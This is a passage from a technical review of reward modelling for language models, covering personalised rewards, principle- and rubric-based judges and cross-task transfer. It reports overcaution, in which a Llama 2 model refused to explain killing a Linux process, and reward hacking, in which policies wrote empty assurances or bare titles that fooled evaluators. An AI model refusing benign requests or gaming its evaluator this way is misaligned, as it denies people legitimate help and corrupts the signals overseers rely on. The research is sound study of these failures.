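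Such a change can be large. With Chu's KL weight of 0.004, a difference of 0.1 in $\Phi$ multiplies the optimal odds between two answers by $e^{0.3 \times 0.1/0.004}$, or about 1,800. The improvement therefore most likely comes from a different and better reward, but the promised protection against a worse reward is missing.

### Each user as a task

*FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) treats each user as a task and shows the model some of that user's earlier votes, so the same answer to the same prompt can get different scores for different people.

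In each training step, the model reads a few comparisons from one user, then a new prompt with two answers. The outer loss measures how well it predicts which answer that user chose. As in RL², the inner update changes no weights, and the model learns about the user only from the comparisons in its context. The reward is the implicit one from direct preference optimisation, so the same 3-billion-parameter network is both the reward model and the policy. At test time, the model reads a new user's comparisons in its context and writes an answer for them.

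Real votes sorted by user are scarce, so Singh and colleagues generated more than a million artificial ones. Their largest test used 1,500 invented people who differed in age, sex and location. At first, the descriptions of these people were too vague to settle many choices. For example, a person with no stated diet might prefer a vegan cake in one comparison and a steakhouse in the next. The team had GPT-4o add details whenever a description didn't determine the answer. This reduced the uncertainty in the artificial judge's choices on a given comparison from about that of a 66–34 split to about that of a 97–3 split.

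| Method | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|
| The original model given the user's votes, with no training | 63.2% |
| Preference training on everyone's votes together | 72.4% |
| FSPO with eight votes | 82.6% |
| FSPO, writing a description of the user first | 90.3% |
| The original model given the true description | 90.9% |

The last two rows fit the finding by Pitis and colleagues that models apply a standard fairly well once they know what it is. Most of the remaining difficulty was in working out who the user was. Eight binary votes can distinguish at most $2^8 = 256$ kinds of user, so the model must also rely on what it has learned about which preferences go together.

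An AI judge chose the winners in much the same way as the training votes were produced, which favours FSPO. A study with 50 real people is therefore more informative. They preferred FSPO's answers to the original model's 68% of the time, and to those of a model trained by imitation 72% of the time. The study didn't include the model trained on everyone's votes together.

### Learning a few weights per person

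Another way to personalise a reward model is to keep most of it the same for everyone. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, build each person's reward from shared base rewards $\phi_k$ and personal weights $w_{u,k}$:

$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_{k} w_{u,k}\,\phi_k(x,y).$$

Meta Reward Modeling used just two base rewards. It starts every user at the same weights $w_0$ and takes one gradient step, the inner update, on a few of that user's votes. The outer loss is the Bradley–Terry loss on the user's other votes after that step, and it trains both $w_0$ and the base rewards. Users whose votes remain hard to predict count for more. At test time, a new user starts at $w_0$ and gets the same kind of step.

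Suppose the base rewards measured accuracy and length, and the shared starting weights were 1 and 0.2. (Learned base rewards may not have such clear meanings.) A new user sees two equally accurate answers and picks the one that is shorter by 2 units. The starting reward for this answer is 0.4 lower than for the other, which gives it a 40% chance of being preferred. One gradient step with a learning rate of 0.5 changes the weight on length by $0.5 \times 0.6 \times (-2) = -0.6$, from 0.2 to −0.4. The reward model now gives the shorter answer a 69% chance. One comparison reversed the predicted preference because there were only two weights to adjust.

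It also means one careless vote can reverse it, so the starting point matters. On PRISM, a dataset of conversations rated by people around the world, fitting each user's weights without the meta-learned starting point gave 63.1% accuracy, lower than the 64.4% from a single reward model for everyone. With the meta-learned starting point, accuracy rose to 64.9%.

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, use the same weighted sum but don't simulate adaptation during training. They fit the base rewards and all the training users' weights together, much as a film service might infer a few dimensions of taste from many people's ratings. For a new user, the base rewards stay fixed and only the weights are fitted, using a small logistic regression. The user compares pairs of answers, and each new pair is the one whose outcome is most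 uncertain given the user's earlier choices. In simulations, 15 pairs chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 chosen at random.

The team then recruited 28 volunteers. Each compared 15 pairs of answers so that the method could learn their weights, then judged 15 more pairs, each containing GPT-4o's default answer and a version adapted to the volunteer. The adapted version won 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%). That is impressive with only 15 comparisons per volunteer to learn from, especially since the base rewards came from artificial users. But the volunteers didn't judge answers adapted to someone else, so part of the gain could come from changes that most people would have liked.

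This 67% gain is over GPT-4o, so it isn't comparable with FSPO's 68% gain over a model with 3 billion parameters.

### Do they beat plain training on varied data?

The most useful comparisons are between an adaptive method and a single model trained on the same pool of votes. The figures for Cai and colleagues' method come from the version built on the same pretrained reward model as the pooled baseline. A version built on a newer reward model scored slightly higher.

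| Experiment | Pooled votes | Adaptive method | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia, 18 new subjects | 60.3% | 66.9% | GPT-4's preference over a Reddit answer |
| Singh and colleagues, artificial users | 72.4% | 82.6% | AI judge's preference over the original model |
| Cai and colleagues, new PRISM users | 64.2% | 64.9% | Accuracy on real people's votes |
| Cai and colleagues, new summary labelers | 67.8% | 69.0% | Accuracy on real people's votes |

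The adaptive method scores higher in every comparison, but the gain is around one point where real people cast the votes. Shenfeld and colleagues also report large gains with artificial users. On a dataset where a language model played users with assigned traits, their method's win rate was more than 25 points higher than that of pooled training, using fewer than ten votes from each new user.

The difference probably comes from how much the users disagree. In that dataset, one user might want long answers and another short ones, so a pooled model can't satisfy both, as with the pooled Enduro votes. Real labelers disagree less systematically. OpenAI had trained the people who voted on the summaries to apply the same standard, but they still agreed with each other only about 71% of the time. A pooled model already predicts 68% of their votes, so adding information about who voted can improve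 it only a little.

An adaptive method also uses information that the pooled model never gets. In Cai and colleagues' summary experiment, the adaptive method received 50 votes from each new labeler. Trained on 100 votes per labeler, it was 69.0% accurate on new labelers. The pooled model was 67.8% accurate with the same training data and only 68.2% accurate with 150 votes per labeler. The extra training votes didn't make up for the lack of votes from the new labelers, but the experiment doesn't show whether more varied votes would have.

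FSPO's advantage depended heavily on having enough votes from each new user and enough training data. With four votes per new user instead of eight, its win rate was 72.1%, about the same as pooled training, and with one vote it was 65.7%. With eight votes but only a quarter of the training data, it was 69.5%. A developer with a small dataset, or with users who won't answer eight questions, might do just as well with pooled training, which is simpler.

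None of these experiments compares spending a fixed budget on meta-learning with spending it on votes about more kinds of request. For new subject areas, I would expect more varied votes to bring much of the same benefit as meta-learning, because the prompt usually shows the subject and one network can learn to respond to it. But if users with different preferences write similar prompts, the network can't tell them apart, no matter how many votes a developer collects from other people.

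Meta-learning can also help a developer use varied data without adaptation at test time. *A Tale of Two Problems* (2026) trains the reward model in an inner problem and chooses how to weight the training datasets in an outer one. The aim is to find weights that can't be changed to improve results on one validation set without worsening them on another. This addresses the problem of task proportions in InstructGPT's data, but it requires labelled validation data for every ability the developer cares about.

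### When the new task has no votes

Jia's method and MetaRM need no votes on the new task, which makes them cheap but limits what they can learn. In the earlier example of stories and summaries, nothing in the training data set the sign $s(x)$ for headlines, which determines whether longer ones are better. Suppose both signs are equally likely, and judges follow their real preference 75% of the time. The majority among independent votes then identifies the sign with these probabilities:

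| Votes on headlines | Chance of the right sign |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 75% |
| 3 | 84% |
| 15 | 98% |

If headlines vary in length regardless of whether longer ones should score higher or lower, a million unlabelled headlines leave the chance of guessing the right direction at 50%. MetaRM's inner step would spread out the headlines' scores, but in whichever direction the reward model already scored them.

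The example answers in Jia's method can carry some information about the standard. Suppose 90% of the example headlines are short, but the reward model wrongly scores long ones 1 point higher, with $\beta = 1$. The odds of a short headline fall from 9 to $9/e$, or about 3.3, so the policy still writes a short one 77% of the time. But the reward model still scores long headlines higher, and correcting that would take votes on headlines or a written instruction that they should be short.

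## Telling the reward model what to judge: principles and rubrics

In the headline example, 15 noisy votes gave a 98% chance of learning whether people wanted long or short headlines. The instruction "Prefer short headlines" could make those votes unnecessary if the reward model can apply written instructions.

Several teams have built reward models that judge a response against a principle $p$, a written statement of the standard, so the reward becomes $r(x,y,p)$. The reward model then has less to infer from the prompt, and a developer can change the standard by editing a sentence, whereas Christiano and colleagues had to collect new votes and train again.

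### One prompt, two principles

Suppose a user asks whether cooked rice can go in the freezer. Answer A is "Yes, for about a month." Answer B also explains how to cool, pack and reheat the rice. A is better under the principle "Answer as briefly as possible", but B is better under "Include practical detail".

If 75% of judges choose the intended answer under each principle, the Bradley–Terry reward gap between A and B is 1.10 under the first principle and −1.10 under the second. If a reward model's input contains only the prompt and the answers, and it trains on equal numbers of votes from each principle, it learns a gap of zero, as with the pooled Enduro votes. If the input also includes the principle, the model can learn both gaps.

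In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) note that a customer service chatbot may need to be brief and a research assistant thorough, so the same two answers to a prompt should get different rewards in each setting.

### A test on new principles

Yu and colleagues wrote 200 principles by hand, covering the content, structure, tone, logic and style of answers. They set 50 aside for RABench, a benchmark of how well reward models apply principles they did not train on. They built it in four steps:

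1. They took prompts about chat, mathematics, code and safety from RewardBench, without the original answers or votes.
2. Ten language models answered the prompts while trying to follow a given principle.
3. Four language models scored and ranked the answers by how well they followed it. An algorithm then kept the longest ranking that enough of the four supported.
4. Two people checked each ranking, and the team kept it only if both accepted it.

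This left 1,002 rankings, equivalent to 31,806 pairs, which works out to eight to nine answers per ranking. The two checkers agreed 89% of the time, but their Cohen's kappa was only 0.57. Kappa rescales agreement so that chance scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1. If $c$ is the rate of chance agreement, then $(0.89-c)/(1-c)=0.57$, which gives $c \approx 0.74$. Chance agreement was this high because both checkers accepted most rankings.

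The reward model, also called RewardAnything, takes a principle, a prompt and a group of answers. It writes out its reasoning, then scores and ranks the answers. The team trained it with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several outputs for the same input and reinforces those with above-average reward. Here each output is a judgment, and 85% of its reward depends on how well it matches the reference scores and ranking, with the rest for format.

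Some ranking errors are worse than others. If three answers deserve scores of 5, 2 and 1, swapping the first two is a bigger mistake than swapping the last two. A vote for one answer over another doesn't show how much better it is.

Yu and colleagues report that existing reward models generalised poorly to the benchmark's principles, while RewardAnything adapted to them without retraining. These principles were new, but the same people wrote them and the training principles, using the same five headings. The benchmark is therefore better evidence of how well a model follows new instructions on familiar matters, such as tone and detail, than of how well it applies specialist standards, such as those for prescribing a drug.

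### A reward model that writes its own principles

Writing principles for every kind of request would take a lot of work. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek trained a reward model to write them itself, as Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*.

They first checked whether principles help. On a set of difficult chat comparisons, GPT-4o was right 76.1% of the time without principles and 75.9% with principles it had written. When they kept only the principles that had led to the right verdict, accuracy rose to 77.8%. For a weaker model, Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters, the filtered principles raised accuracy from 59.1% to 68.0%. The filter used the correct answers to the test questions, so these gains are an estimate of what well-chosen principles could achieve.

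The resulting reward model, DeepSeek-GRM, is generative like GRAM but generates much more text than a single letter. It takes the prompt and the answers, generates principles that suit them, critiques each answer against those principles, and gives each answer a whole-number score from 1 to 10.

The model first learned to imitate sampled judgments that had reached the right result. It was then trained with reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 if it gave the best answer the highest score and −1 if it did not. It learned to write principles that led to correct verdicts, without anyone labelling the principles themselves as good or bad.

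Because the model samples its text, running it again gives different principles and perhaps different scores. Liu and colleagues improved the reward by running the model up to 32 times and adding up each answer's scores. A single run has only ten possible scores, so ties are common, but a sum of 32 scores can be anything from 32 to 320. They also trained a second model, the meta reward model, to predict whether a judgment was correct, and discarded the half of the runs it rated least likely to be correct before adding up the scores.

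The next table compares these versions with a standard reward model built on the same 27-billion-parameter network. The PPE benchmark has separate parts for people's votes and for answers that are objectively right or wrong. RMB tests helpfulness and harmlessness.

| Reward model | RewardBench | PPE votes | PPE correctness | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, one score per answer | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
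| DeepSeek-GRM, one run | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 runs | 88.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 69.7 | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, best 16 of 32 runs | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |

The principles clearly help. Without them, the average for a single run fell from 69.9 to 67.5, and adding up the scores from eight runs raised it only to 68.0.

Voting over 32 runs raises the score only from 67.9 to 71.0. The 67.9 is the average for one run with the random sampling used for voting, whereas the single run in the table always took the most probable next token. If each verdict independently had a 68% chance of being right, a majority of 32 would be right about 98% of the time. The much smaller gain means that most errors recur from run to run, whichever principles the model writes.

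The better model also changes from column to column. On RMB's pairwise harmlessness comparisons, DeepSeek-GRM was right 76.1% of the time and the standard model 51.0%, about the same as guessing. On PPE's code comparisons, DeepSeek-GRM was right 50.1% of the time and the standard model 68.8%. A principle such as "The code must work" doesn't much help a model that can't tell whether the code works. When the team gave DeepSeek-GRM the correct answer for comparison, its accuracy on PPE correctness rose from 59.8% to 91.6%.

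Written judgments are also less trustworthy than they look. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared models' critiques with human critiques of the same pairs. When a leading generative reward model chose the right answer, its critique was still flawed in 20–30% of cases. For example, some critiques missed the main fault and objected to a phrase instead. A verdict has only two possible values, so training that rewards correct verdicts also rewards lucky guesses. Adding a reward for critiques that matched the human ones improved accuracy.

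Reasoning before the verdict does not always make a judge more useful. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compared judges that reasoned first with judges that answered directly, and found that policies trained with the direct judges were mostly better.

### Interference between kinds of judgment

A generative reward model meant to judge every task needs training on many kinds of judgment, and these can interfere with one another. In *RM-OPD*, Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter judge on a mixture of comparisons, adding one subject to the mixture at a time. The table gives the judge's accuracy on three parts of RewardBench.

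| Training data | Safety | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9% | 86.6% | 86.8% |
| Mathematics | 68.9% | 96.4% | 91.6% |
| Mathematics and code | 68.0% | 94.0% | 93.4% |
| Mathematics, code and safety | 82.2% | 92.6% | 93.8% |

Training on mathematics made the judge worse at safety. Adding the other subjects then lowered its mathematics score by 3.8 points, although the score stayed well above its starting point. Its code score improved throughout.

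The mathematics of a single training step explains how this can happen. Take two subjects whose losses have gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$, with weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ in the mixture. With a small learning rate $\eta$, one step changes the loss on the first subject by about

$$-\eta\,(\lambda_1\, g_1\cdot g_1 + \lambda_2\, g_1\cdot g_2).$$

The first term is the progress from the subject's own data. The second is the effect of the other subject, which is harmful when the two gradients point in opposing directions. Each further subject adds another term like the second. Suppose the two subjects have equal weights and gradients of length 1, with an inner product of −0.6. The loss on each subject then falls by $\eta(0.5-0.3)=0.2\eta$, compared with $0.5\eta$ from its own data alone.

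Su and colleagues also blame the reward, which depends only on the final verdict. It gives every word of a long critique the same credit or blame, so it contains little information about which step to change.

Their remedy is to train a separate specialist judge for each subject, freeze the specialists, and then combine what they learned in a new student. The student writes its own judgments, and the specialist for the relevant subject gives the probability it would have assigned to each token. This is called on-policy distillation because the student learns from a teacher's response to the student's own text. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the specialist gives it 0.15, the training signal is $\log(0.15/0.6)=-1.39$, which makes the token less likely.

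The team also had to balance the subjects, because judgments about mathematics are long and supplied 63% of the tokens, compared with 22% for code and 15% for safety. Giving each subject equal influence would mean multiplying the signals for mathematics, code and safety by about 0.53, 1.52 and 2.26 respectively. Without reweighting, accuracy dropped by 3.4 points on code and 2.5 on safety, and hardly changed on mathematics.

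Specialists can also use written criteria, such as whether a refusal is excessive. The student learns to apply these criteria without seeing them in its prompt. This raised average accuracy by 1.7 points but made judgments about a quarter longer.

The next table gives results for judges built on Qwen2.5 7B. Each specialist is tested only on its own subject, so the last column shows results from three separate models.

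| Benchmark | Mixed training | RM-OPD | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 70.1 | 71.6 | 72.6 |
| RewardBench | 89.1 | 91.5 | 92.0 |
| RewardBench 2, safety and mathematics | 61.6 | 69.1 | 73.8 |
| JudgeBench, mathematics and code | 57.8 | 69.3 | 69.7 |

RM-OPD closes about 60% of the gap between mixed training and the specialists on RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, about 80% on RewardBench and nearly all of it on JudgeBench.

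Outside mathematics, code and safety, the results are mixed. For the judge built on a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, accuracy on ordinary chat was 59.4% before any of this training, 58.1% after mixed training and 61.0% with RM-OPD. RM-OPD beat mixed training by 5.3 points at picking the best of several pieces of creative writing, but lost by 2.8 points at judging pairs. Combining the three specialists evidently preserves their skill in those subjects but doesn't produce a good judge of creative writing.

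### One question for a whole dataset

A principle can be so general that it fits every prompt in a dataset. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a policy on questions such as "Is the answer correct?" Their method, RLME, shows an evaluator the problem and the finished solution and uses its probability of replying "Yes":

$$r(x,y)=\log p(\text{Yes}\mid x,y,q).$$

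Here $q$ is the question. A probability of 0.9 gives a reward of −0.11, and 0.3 gives −1.20. With several questions or evaluators, the reward is a weighted sum.

The first experiment used a 4-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The model being trained also evaluated the solutions, and it didn't have the correct answers in either role. Accuracy still rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did with a verifiable reward. A model can learn from its own evaluations because checking a finished solution is often easier than producing one.

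Changing the question put to the reward model changed what the policy learned. In one experiment, the prompt included the correct answer during training and a random wrong answer during testing. Policies trained with a question about correctness, or with a verifiable reward, learned to rely on the supplied answer and often argued for the wrong one. A policy rewarded for solutions that followed logically from the problem, even if their answers were wrong, solved over 80% of the test problems.

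A general question can also transfer to a new dataset. Rentschler and Roberts trained a policy on 1,600 reading-comprehension examples, using a verifiable reward plus a question about whether the passage supported the answer. On a new dataset of passages that contradict common knowledge, 70.4% of its answers agreed with the passage, compared with 61.8% for a policy trained on the verifiable reward alone. But its average accuracy on the original datasets was lower, at 57.0% against 62.1%.

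When training in the arithmetic experiment continued for long enough, the reward kept rising while accuracy collapsed, a case of over-optimisation. The policy had learned to write empty assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", and the evaluator tended to accept them.

Averaging four different evaluators made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse, because the policy found assurances that most of them accepted. Including the correct answer in some of the evaluator's prompts helped. Accuracy stayed stable when 10% of the prompts included the answer and declined slightly when only 1% did.

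Surprisingly, 1% is enough, possibly because once an assurance gets a "Yes" for right and wrong solutions alike, most prompts no longer distinguish between them. The few prompts that include a correct answer still do, so they provide nearly all the remaining incentive to be right. This remedy requires tasks with known answers, so it doesn't work for tasks such as writing a letter of condolence.

### Instructions that change during training

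Fixed criteria have a similar weakness to fixed votes. *EvoRS* (2026) notes that explicit criteria can expose shortcuts but may not cover new kinds of answer the policy starts to write. Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Evaluative Thinking*, address this weakness with Meta Policy Optimization, in which a second language model revises the judge's instructions during training.

At regular intervals, the second model reads a sample of prompts, the policy's answers, the judge's scores and the current rubric, which is the list of criteria and points the judge uses. It looks for scoring errors and loopholes, proposes a revision for each sampled answer, and merges the revisions into one rubric. Its instructions are the same for every task, but the rubrics become specific to each task. The judge and the second model keep the same weights throughout, so only the rubric changes.

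In the main experiment, the team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy to write argumentative essays. GPT-4o then compared the essays, and the team turned its choices into Elo ratings.

| Judge's instructions | Rating with 32-billion judge | Rating with 72-billion judge |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rubric, fixed | 984 | 1111 |
| Expert's rubric, fixed | 1084 | 706 |
| Simple rubric, revised during training | 1168 | 1244 |

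The 133-point gap between the first and last rows for the larger judge means that the higher-rated policy wins about 68% of comparisons. The rating of 706 comes from a failed run in which the policy often wrote only a title and the judge often gave it 4 or 5 out of 5. The team repeated this set-up twice, and it failed both times. Policies trained with revised rubrics also wrote bare titles at times, but later revisions closed the loophole.

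Kim and colleagues found smaller benefits elsewhere. Compared with the simple fixed rubric, revising the rubric raised accuracy on ethical judgments from 63.8% to 68.6%, and on competition mathematics from 48.8% to 50.4%. Revision also beat the simple rubric on summaries of legislation, but GPT-4o preferred a policy trained on a fixed rubric that GPT-4o itself had helped to write. Mathematics may have gained least because a solution's correctness depends on its particular steps, which a general rubric can't list.

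### Who chooses the criteria?

One objection is that principles and rubrics only move the problem, since nobody could write a rule for a good letter of condolence. "Be sincere but not sentimental" is a reasonable principle, but the reward model still has to detect sentimentality. Rentschler and Roberts accept that their method replaces designing a reward function with designing questions.

Still, a written standard can specify how much each fault matters, which votes cannot. In the earlier example, votes made a spelling mistake count for more than a wrong drug dose. A rubric could instead give 6 points for the correct dose, 2 for a warning about interactions, 1 for clarity and 1 for spelling. An answer with only the dose wrong would get 4 of the 10 points, and an answer with only a spelling mistake would get 9. The weights are also explicit, so people who disagree with them can dispute them.

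Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, offer a reply to the objection, which is to derive the criteria from documents. A language model read about 100,000 scientific and technical documents and wrote questions about them, each with 5 to 10 weighted criteria. A smaller model then judged the policy's answers. It could see the relevant passage, but the policy could not. If $s_j$ is the number of points awarded for criterion $j$ and $w_j$ the maximum, the reward is

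$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_j s_j}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

After training, an 8-billion-parameter policy earned 71.7% of the available points on new questions. It also outscored its starting model on four outside math and science benchmarks, which is better evidence because those scores don't depend on the rubrics.

Splitting the judgment into criteria also reduces random error. If the score on each criterion has independent noise with standard deviation $\tau$, the noise in the total is $\tau/\sqrt{M}$, where $M=(\sum_j w_j)^2/\sum_j w_j^2$ is the effective number of criteria. For the drug rubric, $M=100/42$, or about 2.4, so noise of 0.2 per criterion becomes 0.13 in the total. It would be 0.10 if all four criteria had equal weight. But Bhattarai and colleagues concede that systematic errors do not average out. If confident wording raises the score on every criterion by 0.1, it raises the total by 0.1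 however many criteria there are.

The documents resolve the objection only where a trustworthy document exists. Another option is to learn the criteria from results. In *ADAPRA*, Naik, Chari and colleagues (2026) had a language model compare strong and weak attempts by an AI agent at 38 data science competitions and extract 17 criteria, such as trying a more powerful model after the first one works. They added two more about learning from earlier attempts. A supervising agent then used the criteria to correct the working agent, and adapted them to each competition. The working agent's average leaderboard position rose by 24.5 percentile points over its original set-up on these competitions, and by 14.8 on 54 harder ones. Much of the gain came from letting the agent keep its files between attempts. The supervision itself added 8.2 points on the easier competitions.

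*Self-Evolving Language Models through Co-evolved Discriminative Rubrics* describes training a model to write criteria for each question. The model earns a reward when its criteria lead a small, fixed judge to rank a pair of answers correctly. Like the data science method, this requires some prior indication of which attempts are better. Competition leaderboards provide it for the data science method, while this method uses pairs built from the policy's own answers. For tasks without such evidence, someone still has to decide what a good answer is.

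## Does a better reward model make a better language model across tasks?

Developers usually choose a reward model by how accurately it picks the better of two answers, but they want it to train a better language model. This accuracy only loosely predicts how good the trained model will be, partly because the model can also improve on tasks that its reward never covered.

### Changing the prompts and the reward separately

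Verifiable rewards are usually used with mathematics prompts and reward models with chat prompts. If a policy trained with a reward model is better at conversation, the reason could be its prompts or its reward. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the prompts and the reward separately in *Where and What to Reward?*.

Every run started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a text predictor with 4 billion parameters, and made 15 passes through 5,000 prompts. All runs used PPO with the same settings and no KL penalty. The prompts were maths problems, questions from many subjects, chat requests (such as one for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong), or a mixture of these. The verifiable reward depended on whether the final answer matched a known one. The learned reward came from a public model in the Skywork-Reward-V2 series.

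In the table, the maths score is the share of 500 problems solved, and the code score is the share of 164 programming problems solved. The chat score is how often an AI judge preferred the policy's answer to GPT-4 Turbo's, corrected for answer length.

| Training prompts | Reward | Maths | Code | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Verifiable | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Maths | Reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% |
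| Many subjects | Verifiable | 77.6% | 84.2% | 35.1% |
| Many subjects | Reward model | 78.6% | 78.0% | 47.8% |
| Maths and chat | Reward model | 78.6% | 81.1% | 54.0% |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

The starting model solved 71.6% of the maths problems, so every combination helped, and by similar amounts. The test sets are small, so chance typically shifts a score by about 2 points in maths and 3 in code. The policy trained on chat did as well at maths as the one trained on maths problems, although only 4.4% of its training prompts, or about 220, were maths-related.

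Training with verifiable rewards carried over much less to conversation. The best chat score from a verifiable reward was 35.1%, compared with 61.2% for the reward model on chat prompts. A different AI judge gave lower scores throughout, but the ranking was the same. The pattern also held for an 8-billion-parameter model, whose chat score rose from 14.2% to 35.6% with a verifiable reward on maths, compared with 63.6% with the reward model on chat.

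The policy trained on maths with the verifiable reward still led the chat policy slightly on two other tests. It solved 14.3% of a set of hard competition problems, compared with 11.7%, and 61.1% of a second set of programming problems, compared with 56.4%.

A developer can also use both rewards in turn. Training on maths with the verifiable reward and then on chat with the reward model gave the highest maths score of any 4-billion-parameter run, 83.2%, with a chat score of 48.8%. The reverse order gave 80.4% on maths and 52.2% on chat. These runs had twice as much training as those in the table, so their scores aren't directly comparable with the table's.

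Verifiable rewards also have a more basic limit. Su, Yu and colleagues report in *Crossing the Reward Bridge* that rule-based checkers apply to surprisingly few tasks, and that performance can get worse as developers add free-form questions from more subjects. To address this, they use a generative model that gives partial scores.

### What the model could already do

The two runs on maths prompts used the same problems in the same order, so only the reward differed. Switching from the verifiable reward to the reward model raised the chat score by 4.4 points. Keeping the reward model but switching from maths to chat prompts raised it by another 26.9 points. Most of the chat policy's lead therefore appeared only when the prompts changed.

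The reward still matters, however. The same switch in reward added 12.7 points on questions from many subjects, probably because an explanation gives a reward model more to evaluate than a calculation does. Its effect on chat prompts is unknown, because prompts such as a request for a place to stay have no known answer for a verifiable reward to check.

The gains in maths and code need a more sceptical reading. The 8-billion-parameter model solved 32.9% of the 164 programming problems before training and 87.2% after training only on maths with a verifiable reward. It could probably already program and learned from training to present a finished solution, since 5,000 maths problems could hardly have taught it to program. The timing supports this explanation. The smaller model solved 7.3% of the programming problems after one pass through the maths problems and 81.1% after five. Yin and colleagues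 themselves attribute the early differences between runs to how quickly each one learned the format.

They also trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that already followed instructions, and there most of the gain in code and maths disappeared:

| Llama policy | Maths | Code | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 43.6% | 54.9% | 20.8% |
| Maths prompts, verifiable reward | 46.8% | 56.7% | 23.3% |
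| Chat prompts, reward model | 47.2% | 56.7% | 35.1% |

The improvement in chat survived, so it can't just be a matter of teaching a raw text predictor to give proper answers.

Format explains less of the improvement in maths. Before chat training, only 1.8% of the smaller Qwen model's answers failed because of their format, while 26.6% failed because of their reasoning. Chat training cut reasoning failures to 20.0%. But these failures include answers that repeat themselves endlessly or just restate the problem, so some of the drop may come from fewer such answers rather than better mathematics.

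The study therefore shows that a learned reward can bring out existing ability in maths and code about as well as a verifiable one, but it is weak evidence that a learned reward can teach a policy mathematics it didn't know. After training on only 1,000 chat prompts, the policy already solved 76.4% of the maths problems and 83.5% of the programming problems, but its chat score was 34.8%. Adding more prompts mostly improved the chat score, although the larger runs also made more updates.

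### Two routes to an unseen request

Suppose a policy gets better at writing database queries, even though none were compared in the reward model's training data. As with InstructGPT's French story, there are two possible explanations.

1. The reward model generalises. Policy training includes prompts that ask for queries, the reward model scores the answers correctly without having learned from any, and the policy learns from those scores.
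2. The policy generalises. Policy training includes no such prompts, and what the policy learned on other requests carries over.

A reward model can influence the policy only by scoring its responses to the training prompts. Even a perfect ability to judge database queries adds nothing to policy training if no prompt leads the policy to write a query.

To separate the policy's own generalisation from the reward model's contribution, a developer could train two policies on the same reward model, include prompts for database queries in only one of the runs, and test both on new queries. Any improvement in the policy trained without those prompts would come from its own generalisation, and any further gain in the other would come from the reward model's scores. Code suits such experiments because a program can run it, so the test doesn't depend on another learned judge.

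*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes applying ordinary RLHF to language models already fine-tuned on Python. The comparisons used to fine-tune the reward model and the policy's prompts contained almost no code. Showing the original models a few code examples in the prompt worked slightly better than RLHF, so a good prompt could replace whatever benefit carried over to code. When the prompt contained buggy code, the RLHF models did no better than the originals.

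In *Policy Filtration in RLHF to Fine-Tune LLM for Code Generation* (Zhang and Shen, 2024), the reward model scores code. It was more reliable on some answers than others, and the researchers consider code especially hard to score because judging it takes long and complex reasoning. They suggest that PPO succeeds anyway because the reward model generalises, and so does the value network, a separate network that predicts during training how much reward an unfinished answer will earn. If they are right, the value network is a third learner to account for, alongside the reward model and the language model, but this part of their argument is speculation.

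Yin and colleagues ran some of their training with a verifiable reward that only checked maths answers. Coding improved as much as it did with a reward model, which shows that the policy can generalise from maths to code without a reward model that does so. InstructGPT's transfer to code could have happened in the same way.

In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the same language model on the same data, one by reinforcement learning and one by imitation. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge with five options per question, a 4-billion-parameter model started at 20.1%, no better than guessing. It rose to 50.5% with reinforcement learning and stayed near its starting score, at 19.6%, with imitation. A 7-billion-parameter model that started at 77.6% kept most of its ability after reinforcement learning, scoring 76.1%, but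 fell to 30.1% after imitation.

Shi and colleagues then looked for internal features that were more active when the trained model succeeded and the original failed, and kept those that recurred across tasks. Disabling these features made the trained model worse on other tasks, and strengthening them in the original model improved its performance without further training. This fits the view that much of the transfer comes from better use of knowledge already in the model.

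The evidence that the reward model matters is strongest for conversation, where Yin and colleagues' policies needed both chat prompts and the reward model's scores to do well. Even there, it's unclear how much the reward model had to generalise, because the chat prompts came from UltraFeedback and a public reward model may well have been trained on comparisons for the same prompts.

Adding prompts does not always help either. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) added 5 million prompts to an existing 1 million and found no improvement. Answers to about 90% of the new prompts already scored above 0.5, so the policy may have had little to gain from them.

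### When the benchmark and the policy disagree

Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, called the underlying problem objective mismatch. They took the term from research on systems that plan using a learned model of their environment, where better predictions don't always lead to better actions. In RLHF, the reward model's accuracy on preference votes can improve without raising the policy's reward, and the policy's reward can rise without improving the finished assistant's test results.

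Their examples include a Llama 2 chat model that refused to explain how to "kill" (stop) a Linux process. They wrote that reward models' accuracy on held-out votes usually peaks at 60–75%, and argued that researchers should investigate what causes the remaining errors. If the cause is disagreement between people, which was common among InstructGPT's labelers, there may be little to fix.

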